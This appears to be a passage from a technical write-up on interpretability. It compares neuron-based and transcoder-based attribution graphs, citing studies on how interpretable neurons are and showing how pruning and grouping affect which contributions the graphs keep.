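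The edge attributions in these graphs can still add up to a fixed total. In their study of neuron circuits, Arora and colleagues treat nonlinear steps as constants when they trace attribution backwards. Where the model multiplies two signals, they assign half the credit to each, which keeps the total attribution the same from layer to layer. Summing signed attributions within a group therefore works much as it does for transcoders.

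For a long time, the main objection to using neurons was that they are too hard to interpret, but recent evidence is more favourable. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have either a single function or one that matters far more than the rest, though some have several unrelated functions. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

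*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that, in the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the output at once about 1% of the time or less. It also reports that changing a single neuron is rarely enough to make a model get a fact wrong. It usually takes many neurons, and these generally represent concepts related to the fact.

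Neuron graphs are nevertheless harder to summarise with current tools. Patel and colleagues ran their annotation pipeline on both kinds of graph for the 100 questions about capitals.

| Average per graph | Neurons | Transcoder latents |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 148.1 | 44.6 |
| Nodes placed in a group | 32.1 | 26.8 |
| Share placed in a group | 21.6% | 60.2% |

In one example, the transcoder graph had a group for Vermont, the intermediate step to Montpelier, but the neuron graph didn't. Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons don't correspond to a clean concept.

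The descriptions may be partly at fault. The pipeline labels a neuron mainly from texts that activate it, which can be misleading. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" for both the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. An automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention John. In the ADAG experiments, too, the eight preceding tokens were often not enough to explain why neurons beyond the first three layers fire. Grouping neurons by their effects would probably recover more of them, but the comparison didn't test that.

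The logical overlap also remains. Suppose one neuron writes 0.6g on every S-word, and another fires only on "short" and writes 0.4g + w. With the same weights for "say S" as before, the edges are 1.2 and 1.8. A dictionary with partial absorption at δ = 0.4 would produce the same two edges.

The second neuron would pass both tests for a clean neuron. It has a single function because it responds to one word, and it wouldn't count towards the 1% in Shone and Dunlap's study because "short" and "starts with S" are related concepts. Neither study measured how often a neuron for a subcase also writes the general direction, so nobody knows how common such pairs are.

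In a neuron graph, the split of 1.2 and 1.8 comes from how the model itself stores the information, so retraining a dictionary can't change it. If the general neuron doesn't activate on "short", the model really does handle that word differently at that point.

A neuron graph can also lose a contribution that many neurons share. By default, ADAG drops any neuron that supplies less than 0.5% of the total to be explained. If 300 neurons each supplied 0.3%, they would account for 90% of that total, but none would appear in the graph. Since facts tend to be spread over many neurons with related meanings, grouping before pruning matters at least as much for neurons as for latents.
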